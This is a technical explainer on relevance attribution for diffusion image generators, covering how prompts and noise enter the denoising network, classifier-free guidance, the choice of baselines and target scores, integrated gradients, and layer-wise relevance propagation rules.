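# Relevance attribution for diffusion image generators: tracing regions of a generated picture back to the inputs

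## How a diffusion generator uses its inputs, and what attribution asks

A diffusion image generator is a neural-network system that produces a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Most of these systems also take a conditioning signal, an input that steers the result. This is usually a written prompt, but sometimes a reference image, a sketch or a recording of brain activity. In relevance attribution, someone marks a region of the finished picture, such as the hat in a portrait, and the method scores how much each input contributed to that region. For the prompt "a woman in a red hat", the scores should show how much of the hat came from "red", how much from "hat", and how much from elsewhere. The meaning such scores can have depends on where the inputs enter the generator and how it then uses them.

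### From noise to picture

The denoising network, which does most of the work, learns a simple task. Developers take a real image, blend it with a known amount of random noise, and adjust the network until it can predict the noise from the blend. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, write the blend as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

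where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ is the step number. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image survives; it shrinks as $t$ grows. Some networks predict the clean image instead of the noise. The choice matters little, because rearranging the equation turns one prediction into the other.

To generate a picture, a program called the sampler starts at the noisy end. It draws $x_T$, an array of pure noise, and repeats one update until $t$ reaches 0:

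$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network with trained weights $\theta$, and $c$ is the conditioning signal. $\alpha_t$ is the signal kept in a single noising step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$. The sampler subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales what is left, and (in this version) adds a little fresh noise $\eta$ of size $\sigma_t$. Every step uses the same network and weights.

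Samplers differ in the details. Stable Diffusion 3, an openly released text-to-image generator, takes 50 steps, according to Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models. Its network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the array should move, rather than the noise. Its sampler solves an ordinary differential equation and adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise, prompt and settings together determine the picture.

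Running the loop on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved it into a smaller space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns the latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers per cell, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers). Generating from a prompt alone doesn't require the encoder. The sampler draws noise in the shape of a latent, runs the loop on it, and calls the decoder once at the end. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so a word can affect a region of the picture only through the latent.

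Each call of the network takes the current latent, the step number and the conditioning signal. The inputs to a whole run are the initial noise, any noise added during sampling, the step numbers and the conditioning signal. The initial noise enters once, at the start, while the prompt enters at every step. After the first step the latent carries some of the prompt's effect, so a relevance score given to the latent halfway through the run mixes the effects of the noise and the prompt.

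### How a condition enters the network

A text encoder, typically trained beforehand and then frozen, splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each into a vector that the denoising network can use. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a fixed length of 77 tokens. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "red hat", the vector for "hat" may already contain information about "red". A score for a token's vector is therefore only roughly a score for the word.

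Stable Diffusion 1 uses a U-Net as its denoising network. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the grid stage by stage, enlarges it again, and copies fine detail across from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The step number enters as a vector that the network adds to its activations (the numbers it computes along the way). The prompt enters through cross-attention, the mechanism that Rombach and colleagues built into their U-Net. Write $X$ for the matrix of picture activations, with one row for each of $N$ positions, and $C$ for the matrix of token vectors, with one row for each of $M$ tokens. The layer computes queries, keys and values:

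$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = CW_K, \qquad V = CW_V$$

and combines them as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold learned weights, $d$ is the length of each query and key vector, and $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one number for every pair of a picture position $i$ and a token $j$. This number is large when the query at $i$ and the key of $j$ point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these numbers from growing too large. The softmax turns each row into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ of the tokens' value vectors, which the layer adds to the position's existing vector. Real layers have several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

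For one token $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ across the picture form an attention map, which some methods use directly as an explanation. Because each row sums to 1, a token can gain weight at a position only if other tokens lose it there. If the condition is a single vector, a case Lu sets as an exercise, the softmax has one entry per row, and that entry is always 1. Every position then receives the same value vector, and the attention map is uniform however strongly the condition affects the picture.

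Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the sequence through a stack of similar blocks. A 64 by 64 latent cut into 2 by 2 patches gives 1,024 picture tokens. Some diffusion transformers keep a separate cross-attention layer for the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 instead uses joint attention. It computes queries, keys and values for the text tokens and the picture tokens with separate weights, joins the two sets end to end, and applies the attention formula once to the combined sequence.

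Joint attention changes what a weight means, because a picture position divides its attention among the words and all the other patches, rather than among the words only as in a U-Net's cross-attention. Information also flows from patches into text tokens, and the text tokens change from block to block. Deep in the network, the row that began as "hat" contains a good deal of information about the picture so far. To credit the prompt, a method therefore has to trace the contribution back to the token vectors as they entered the network, rather than stop at the text rows in block 20.

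There is a further route, with no attention weights for the condition at all. Budny, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers*, describe it for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The text encoders also produce a pooled vector $p$, a single summary of the whole prompt. Small networks process $p$ and the step number $t$ separately, and the generator adds the results into one vector, from which each block computes a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a gate $\rho$. With $h$ for the block's activations, the attention part of the block becomes

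$$\tilde h = \gamma \circ \mathrm{Norm}(h) + \beta, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \rho \circ \mathrm{Attention}(\tilde h)$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ standardises the activations, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{Attention}(\tilde h)$ is short for attention with queries, keys and values computed from $\tilde h$. A second scale, shift and gate do the same for the rest of the block.

The values of $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\rho$ depend only on the prompt and the step number, so, as Budny and colleagues point out, their derivative with respect to the current latent is zero. The same values apply at every picture position, so this route provides no spatial map. Its effect can still vary across the picture, because the scale multiplies activations that differ by position. The original diffusion transformer received its condition only through this route, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses it alongside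 joint attention. Looking only at attention weights in a model that uses both leaves out part of the prompt's influence.

Conditions that are pictures often take more direct paths. Rombach and colleagues also attached conditions to the latent as extra channels. ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion that Lu describes, makes a trainable copy of the U-Net's shrinking half and feeds it a pose diagram or a line drawing. It then adds the copy's outputs to the detail that the U-Net carries across to its enlarging half. As a result, a line in the drawing mainly affects the matching place in the picture, whereas a word can affect any part of it.

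Interpretability research has lagged behind the change in these models' architecture. Lakhani and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found that the vast majority of studies concerned U-Nets.

### Guidance

Most text-to-image systems do not use the network's conditional prediction as it stands. They run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

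$$e = e_u + g\,(e_c - e_u)$$

Here $e_c$ is the prediction with the condition, $e_u$ the prediction without it, $g$ the guidance weight, and $e$ the prediction that the sampler uses in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the technique in the form $(1+w)e_c - w\,e_u$, which is equivalent, with $g = 1 + w$. One network supplies both predictions. During training, Ho and Salimans randomly replaced the condition with a null token, a fixed stand-in for "no condition", and they used the same token at generation time to obtain $e_u$.

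With $g = 0$ the sampler ignores the condition, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, and with $g = 1$ it uses the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1 it moves past the conditional prediction, further from the unconditional one. For example, if one number in the latent has $e_u = 0.2$ and $e_c = 0.3$, then $g = 5$ gives $0.2 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, well outside the range between the two. Lu gives 2 to 5 as the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 3. A higher weight makes individual pictures better and closer to the prompt, but reduces variety.

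The formula complicates attribution. The prompt enters only $e_c$ directly, and the formula multiplies the prompt's effect on that step by $g$, so scores for $e_c$ alone describe a different quantity from scores for the guided prediction $e$. After the first step, $e_u$ also depends on the prompt indirectly, because the network computes it from the current latent, which earlier guided steps have shaped.

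### What attribution asks

Attribution takes a function, a particular input and one number that the function outputs, and assigns a score to each part of the input. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe this as finding the contribution of each input feature $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to one chosen output, and note that other researchers call the score "relevance". For a network that labels photographs, the chosen output is usually the score of one label. A generator outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers, so attribution requires first reducing the region of interest to one number. Tracing a picture back to the training images from which the generator learned to make it is a different problem, called data attribution.

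Two quantities compete for the name "importance", and a small example separates them. Let

$$y = 2a + 10b, \qquad a = 5, \qquad b = 0.1$$

so that $y = 11$. Sensitivity is what a small change would do: raise $a$ by 0.01 and $y$ rises by 0.02, raise $b$ by 0.01 and $y$ rises by 0.1. By that measure $b$ matters five times as much. Contribution is the share of the present value that an input supplied, and here $a$ supplied 10 of the 11 and $b$ supplied 1. Ancona and colleagues use a similar example, a forecast of capital from two investments, one of which has a far higher rate of return. An investor deciding where to put the next pound wants the sensitivities. An investor asking where the money came from wants the contributions, and so does someone asking where the hat came from.

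In a linear function like this one, multiplying each input by its slope gives the contributions exactly ($5 \times 2$ and $0.1 \times 10$), and they add up to the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, state the adding-up requirement, called completeness, as

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_j \phi_j$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score of input $j$ and $x'$ is a baseline, the input that counts as "nothing there". In the example the baseline is $a = b = 0$. They also proved that completeness and two other common axioms together force this slope-times-input answer (with the input measured from the baseline) whenever the function is linear. For curved functions there is a remainder, which can grow with the curvature.

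The shortcut of multiplying slope by input can fail badly in networks because they are nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, so slope times input is also zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Something similar can happen in an attention layer. When "hat" has nearly all the attention weight at some position, a small change to its key barely changes that weight, even though the word supplies almost everything the position takes from the prompt.

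An experiment by Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, shows how much the two kinds of score can differ in a trained network. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos, and applied several attribution methods to it. The system's path has two wings. Near the centre, where two of the variables are close to zero, a slight nudge determines which wing the path enters next. Sensitivity to those two variables peaks there, but slope times input gives them almost no score because their values are so small. Over 500 sampled points, the correlations between sensitivities and scores of the slope-times-input family were between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised them to at most 0.35. A network with three inputs is much simpler than an image generator, and the exact figures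 will not carry over. But the network forecast very accurately, so poor training doesn't explain the disagreement.

Contributions are hard to assign because inputs are often multiplied together. Take $y = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Setting either input to zero reduces the output by 6, so measuring contribution by removal assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. Slope times input also assigns 6 to each. One could instead assign 3 to each, or all 6 to one of them, but the function doesn't determine which split is right. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a method designed to satisfy completeness, violates it when a network multiplies two inputs.

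Diffusion generators contain many such products. Cross-attention multiplies a weight that depends on both picture and prompt by a value vector from the prompt, and the pooled vector rescales activations from the latent. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output quantity backwards through the network one layer at a time, therefore needs an explicit rule for dividing each product's share of that quantity between its factors.

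## Choosing the region, the target score and the baseline

Before applying an attribution rule, researchers must choose which region of the picture to explain, which number represents it, what counts as one input, and what baseline to compare the inputs with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that researchers often leave unstated.

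### Carrying the mask to the latent

A user draws the region mask on the finished picture, where the hat is visible, but the sampler works on the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1, each latent cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The simplest way to convert the mask is to give each cell a weight equal to the share of its block inside the mask, so a cell on the edge of the hat might get 0.5. Rounding these weights to 0 or 1 can lose small objects. For example, an earring 5 pixels square covers at most 25 of the 64 pixels in any block, so all of its weights would round to 0.

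Cells match blocks only approximately, because the decoder computes each pixel from a neighbourhood of cells. Cells just outside the mask therefore affect the brim of the hat, and cells just inside it affect the background. Widening the mask by one cell includes more of the cells that affect the brim, but also more that affect the background. Alternatively, one can leave the mask in pixels, compute the target score from the decoded picture, and trace the score back through the decoder as well. This keeps the edge where the user drew it, but the attribution method then has to handle the decoder's layers too.

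The LRP algorithm in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* (Auman, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) has no step for selecting a region. It starts from the last activation stored during the run, so the scores concern the whole array. The system displays the relevance maps by passing them through the decoder. This is questionable because the decoder learned to turn image latents into pixels, and a grid of relevance scores is not an image latent. A highly relevant cell may therefore not come out as a bright block. Enlarging each cell's score to fill its 8 by 8 block of pixels looks cruder but preserves the scores.

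### One number for the region

The number that stands for the region can, as Higgs and colleagues note, be one output value or a sum or mean over several. With $m_i$ for the mask weight and $z_i$ for the output value at position $i$, the obvious choice is

$$T(z) = \sum_i m_i z_i$$

On pixels, this measures brightness, which is rarely what the user wants to know about. A black hat has the value zero in every colour channel, so there is nothing to divide among the inputs. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, dealt with dark colours by giving each pixel six channels: $r$, $g$, $b$, $1-r$, $1-g$ and $1-b$. They removed the encoder and decoder and generated 64 by 64 pixel images directly, so a mask would need no conversion. Their relevance score adds up each token's contributions over all pixels and all six channels. Because each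 channel and its complement sum to 1, the total in a correctly encoded picture is always 3 per pixel, whether the picture shows a hat or a bare head. The scores can still indicate which tokens supplied the values.

A plain sum is worse on the latent. The encoder and decoder learned their own code for pictures, in which 0 need not mean "empty", and a latent full of zeros decodes to some particular picture. The signs are arbitrary as well. Suppose a developer reversed the sign of the first number in every cell and adjusted the networks and the starting noise to match. Every prompt would give the same picture as before, but a contribution of +40 through that number would become −40, so a word that had counted towards the hat would now count against it.

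In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) treat the reference value as something the user must choose, because a network that predicts a quantity lacks the natural zero that a classifier's score has at the boundary between labels. One of their test cases is a network that estimates age from a photograph. The reason it predicts 70 rather than 60 may differ from the reason it predicts 70 rather than 0. They also want the relevance scores to keep the unit of the prediction, here years, but latent values have no unit that a viewer would recognise.

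A picture made without the condition can supply the reference. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary zero but not the arbitrary signs. If two latent values in the region go from 0.1 and 0.1 without the prompt to 0.6 and −0.4 with it, the changes are +0.5 and −0.5, and they cancel even though the region looks different. Weighting each value by its own change avoids the cancellation:

$$T(z) = \sum_i m_i d_i z_i, \qquad d_i = z_i^{c} - z_i^{\varnothing}$$

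where $z^c$ and $z^{\varnothing}$ are the latents with and without the condition, and $d$ stays fixed during the attribution. Between the two pictures this target rises by $\sum_i m_i d_i^2$, which is 0.5 in the example. Reversing the sign of a channel reverses both $d_i$ and $z_i$, so the target doesn't change.

There are two ways to compute a baseline "without the condition". One is to run the whole generator again from the same noise with a null prompt, but the new picture may have a different layout, so the mask that covered a hat may now cover sky. The other is to use the unconditional prediction that guidance already computes at each step. The layout then stays the same, but the prompt's effects from earlier steps carry over into that prediction, so subtracting it removes some of what the prompt did. A theorem in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) quantifies this carry-over.

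A detector can also provide a meaningful number. It could be a filter that responds to edges, or a network that scores how much the region looks like a hat, which would restore the natural zero that a classifier has. But the detector becomes part of the function being explained, so if a hat detector responds mainly to brims, the relevance scores will show which words produced a brim.

### What counts as one input

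The finest possible unit is a single number in the conditioning signal. In *Dynadiff* (2025), a system that reconstructs pictures from brain scans, the condition is a set of 257 vectors of 768 numbers each, which would mean 197,376 scores. Most of them would be uninterpretable even if someone had the patience to read them, because the axes of these vectors are largely a matter of convention. Cross-attention uses the token matrix $C$ only through the products $CW_K$ and $CW_V$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

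$$(CA)(A^{-1}W_K) = CW_K$$

and the same holds for $W_V$. Replacing $C$ with $CA$ and adjusting the weights leaves every key, every value and the picture unchanged, yet each dimension is now a mixture of the old ones and gets a different score.

Adding up the scores within a token solves this for methods that multiply gradients by distances from a baseline. The sum is the dot product of the gradient and the token's displacement from the baseline, which is the same for every choice of $A$. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this dot product. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), also on language models, instead takes the length of each token's vector of scores. A token with dimension scores of +4 and −3 gets 1 by the first method and 5 by the second. The lengths depend on the axes, have no sign, and generally don't add up to the change in the output.

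Percentages can hide the sign of a contribution in the same way. Bernold and colleagues take absolute values before normalising across tokens, as does *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both pictures and text. Suppose three words contribute 6, −5 and 1 to the target score. Their absolute shares are 50%, 42% and 8%, so the word that lowered the score appears to have raised it almost as much as the first word did.

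Bernold and colleagues used the token vectors from before the text encoder mixes the words, so that this mixing would not affect the scores. They also masked the padding and the start and end markers so that only meaningful words could receive a score. For a reference image, the natural unit is a patch. For brain recordings, it can be a parcel, which is a small area of the cortex; *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) turns each parcel into one token. For the starting noise, the unit is a latent cell, whose score is the sum of the scores of its four numbers.

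### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Slope times input can fail on curved functions because it uses the slope at only one point. The method of integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

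Here $F$ is the target score as a function of the inputs, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Suppose $F$ rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope at the input is 0, but along the line from the baseline it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the input's attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole output.

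Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$, so the scores add up to the total change. LRP's conservation property is similar but applies to every layer of the network. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. It also recommends checking that the scores add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding points if they don't. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, which adds up to a lot of computation when a generator runs for many steps.

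The total doesn't settle how the inputs share it. Take the earlier product of 2 and 3, written as $F = c_1c_2$ at $(2, 3)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$$

From the baseline $(2, 0)$, $c_1$ doesn't move, so its score is 0. The slope for $c_2$ is 2 all along the line, so its score is $3 \times 2 = 6$. The output is zero at both baselines, so both sets of scores satisfy completeness with the same total. The scores from $(0, 0)$ compare having both factors with having neither, while those from $(2, 0)$ measure what $c_2$ added when $c_1$ was already there. The scores also depend on the path. Going from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ and then to $(2, 3)$ also gives 0 and 6, and completeness holds on any smooth path.

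Baselines used in practice often resemble $(2, 0)$. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses one that keeps the template and special tokens, replaces the user's words with padding, and blacks out the picture. Any input that a baseline leaves unchanged gets a score of zero, however much the output depends on it.

The baseline for a prompt should represent its absence. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a vector of zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. In later work on larger language models, *Jacobian Scopes* finds that integrated gradients perform poorly because the line from zero passes through inputs unlike any the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead uses the mask token of a text diffusion model, which the model has learned to treat as missing information.

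Image generators trained for guidance have something comparable in the null token. *Dynadiff* replaced the brain signal with a constant learned vector in 10% of training iterations, so its network learned to generate images without a recording. Such a baseline is better founded than zeros, but training covers only the two ends of the line between baseline and input, and the network may never have been trained on a vector halfway between "hat" and the null token. The null token also stands for a missing prompt, not a missing word. The brain decoder with one token per parcel comes closer to having a baseline for single inputs. Its developers set a random subset of tokens to zero during training, with a dropout rate that varied between 0 and 1, so the network learned to process a vector of zeros as a missing parcel.

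Replacing a single word with a supposedly neutral token may change how much attention the other words receive. *Segmentation-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the token that opens every prompt as neutral because its value vector adds almost nothing to the picture. But this token usually receives far more attention than any word. Replacing "hat" with a copy of it could therefore change the picture by taking attention away from "red".

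We also have to decide whether to hold the latent fixed. In text diffusion models, *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) holds the partly generated text fixed at a given step, masks the prompt, and integrates from the activations without the prompt to those with it. The same design would suit an image generator, with the latent fixed and the path running from the null prompt to the real one. If the target is a weighted sum of the prediction, the scores add up to $T(e_c) - T(e_u)$, the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Guidance multiplies that gap by $g$, so at a fixed latent the scores for the guided prediction are exactly $g$ times those for the conditional one, and each token's share of the total is the same.

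Zeros are an especially bad baseline for the starting noise. A random latent of 16,384 numbers with unit variance has a length close to $\sqrt{16384} = 128$, and the network never starts from a latent of length 0. A second draw of noise is a better baseline, but the midpoint of a straight line between two draws has a length of only about 91. The arc $\cos(\pi\alpha/2)\,x' + \sin(\pi\alpha/2)\,x$ keeps the length near 128 throughout. Any one draw is arbitrary, so one can average the scores over many draws. The averaged scores then sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows.

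### An early model: local attribution maps

Researchers had already faced most of these decisions in super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, asked which input pixels a network uses to reconstruct one patch of the output, 16 by 16 pixels in their tests. Their target score is the sum of the brightness gradients in the patch, a measure of edges and texture. They used this instead of the pixel values, which mostly follow the brightness of the input at the same place.

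For the baseline they blurred the input image. A black image is a poor "nothing there" for this purpose, because the images between black and the original are dimmed copies that still contain the edges. They also replaced the straight line with a path that gradually reduces the blur:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes I$$

where $I$ is the input image, $\omega(\sigma)$ is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, and $\otimes$ applies the blur. Fine detail returns along the way, and the integral collects the slopes as it does. One hundred points were enough. The choice has a cost: a pixel in a flat patch of sky looks the same blurred or sharp, so its score is zero even if the network uses it.

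To summarise a map, Gu and Dong computed the Gini coefficient $G$ of the absolute scores, the measure economists use for income inequality, and defined a "diffusion index" of $(1 - G) \times 100$. (The name has nothing to do with diffusion generators.) A high index means that many pixels share the credit. They compared it with the receptive field, the area of the input that could affect an output pixel at all, and with PSNR, which measures closeness to the true sharp image in decibels. Some of their results on 150 difficult images were:

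| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| SAN | whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

Across the collected networks, the correlation between the logarithm of the index and reconstruction quality exceeded 0.8. RNAN can draw on the whole image but scores about the same on the index as RRDBNet, so a wide receptive field is not enough to raise the index. A high index also doesn't always improve reconstruction, since RRDBNet has more than four times the index of EDSR but performs no better. The networks drew on wide areas mostly for regular stripes and grids, and much less for people and animals.

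Many later papers use these maps to show that a new design draws on a wider area of the image. *Emulating Self-attention with Convolution for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2025) and *HIMOSA* (2025), which works on satellite images, both present a higher diffusion index as an advantage. *Beyond Subspace Isolation* (2024) applies the maps to light-field images, which record a scene from many angles. *VoDaSuRe* (2026) extends them to 3D scans and compares datasets instead of networks. It finds that models use wider context on scans with fine microstructure than on medical scans.

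The link between reach and quality has held up less well. In *HAT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that SwinIR, a transformer, reconstructs images better than the convolutional network RCAN while using fewer input pixels. They suggest that the 2020 correlation arose because most of the networks were convolutional. They still considered SwinIR's narrow reach a weakness, and designed a transformer that uses more of the image and performs better.

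Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, tested the pixels' influence directly by replacing patches of the input with random patches from other photographs, degraded in the same way, and measuring how the PSNR of the chosen region changed. For RCAN, 31% of patches helped the reconstruction, 21% harmed it and 48% had no effect. In one image, optimising a single pixel in the most harmful patch raised the region's PSNR by 5.13 dB. A diffusion index built on absolute scores is less useful as a measure of quality because it counts helpful and harmful pixels alike.

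Hu and colleagues present their maps as causal and Gu and Dong's earlier maps as showing only correlation, but the two methods also have different target scores. Gu and Dong's score measures how much edge and texture the network drew, while Hu and colleagues' score measures how accurate the result was. If a distant row of windows leads the network to draw crisp stripes in the wrong direction, it raises Gu and Dong's score and lowers Hu and colleagues'. Accuracy usually can't be the target for a picture generated from a prompt, because there is no true picture to compare it with.

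## Passing relevance back through the denoising network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score and moves backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. In a single call of the denoising network, the latent, step number and condition are all given. If the target is a weighted sum of the predicted noise, each output value starts with a relevance equal to its weight times its value, and everything outside the mask starts with zero. Each kind of operation in the network needs a rule for dividing relevance.

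### The basic rule and its variants

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for systems that label photographs. In a linear layer, unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ sends $a_j w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, where $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. LRP sends relevance back in proportion to these contributions:

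$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Suppose unit $k$ has a relevance of 10 and received +3 from one unit and −1 from another. The contributions sum to 2, so the two units get 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance, or 15 and −5. The negative score marks a unit whose contribution reduced the sum. The fractions always add up to 1, so the total is still 10. If every layer preserves its total, the input scores add up to the target score, which is the conservation property.

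Conservation alone doesn't determine the scores. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they give an example of a poor rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. That rule would give the two units 7.5 and 2.5, which hides the second unit's negative contribution.

An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so it passes its relevance back unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule, and notes that one early version of LRP for transformers, from 2022, skipped these functions and the feed-forward layers around them. Slope times input fails where a function is flat, because the slope there is zero, but the identity rule still passes relevance through. In a network that uses the common activation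 function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the identity and proportional rules together give exactly the same scores as slope times input, so LRP differs from that method only where it uses other rules.

One reason to use other rules is that contributions can nearly cancel. If unit $k$ has a relevance of 1 and received 5.0 and −4.9, the basic rule divides by 0.1 and returns 50 and −49. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

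$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the scores shrink to 14.3 and −14.0, but they sum to only 0.29, so 71% of the relevance is lost.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to contributions that agree with the result. With $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, and a superscript + for "replace negative values with zero", it is

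$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'}\left(z_{j'k} + \gamma z_{j'k}^{+}\right)}\,R_k$$

when $z_k$ is positive. When $z_k$ is negative, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the scale in a transformer block.) With $\gamma = 1$ the same unit returns 1.96 and −0.96, which are moderate scores that still sum to 1. The price is a bias towards supporting evidence, and as $\gamma$ grows the opposing unit's score shrinks to zero.

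*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses the gamma rule to reduce noise in vision transformers, where the scores otherwise become erratic over many layers. The team saw no such noise in language models. The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the model and the data. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that many software packages offer only the epsilon rule or the basic rule, although neither is universally recommended. Its toolkit, Zennit, lets users assign a different rule to each type of layer.

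### Convolutions, biases and normalisation

A convolution is a linear layer in which each output cell depends only on a small neighbourhood of input cells, with the same weights at every position, so the formulas above apply unchanged. A 3 by 3 convolution spreads the relevance of one cell over nine cells of the previous layer, and after ten such layers the relevance can reach ten cells in every direction. A relevance map over the latent will therefore extend beyond the mask even without attention layers.

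Most linear layers also add a bias, a learned constant. Bach and colleagues treat it as an extra unit with an activation of 1, which receives relevance like any other unit. If a unit receives 3, −1 and a bias of 2, the total is 4 and the bias takes half of the relevance. That half never reaches the prompt or the latent, so the input scores generally don't add up to the target score. Biases also leave part of each picture unexplained in the redesigned network of Bernold and colleagues.

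Achtibat and colleagues describe two ways to assign all the relevance to the inputs and none to the bias, and both can fail. Dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs can give relevance to an input whose value is zero, which leads to division by zero at the next layer back. Leaving the bias out of the denominator can reverse signs. With contributions of 3 and −4 and a bias of 2, the output is 1, but the denominator without the bias is −1. The input that raised the output then gets −3 times the output's relevance, and the input that lowered it gets +4 times. It is safer to assign the bias its share and report how large that share is.

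The step number needs no special treatment in a U-Net. The network adds the step vector to the activations, so the vector receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum.

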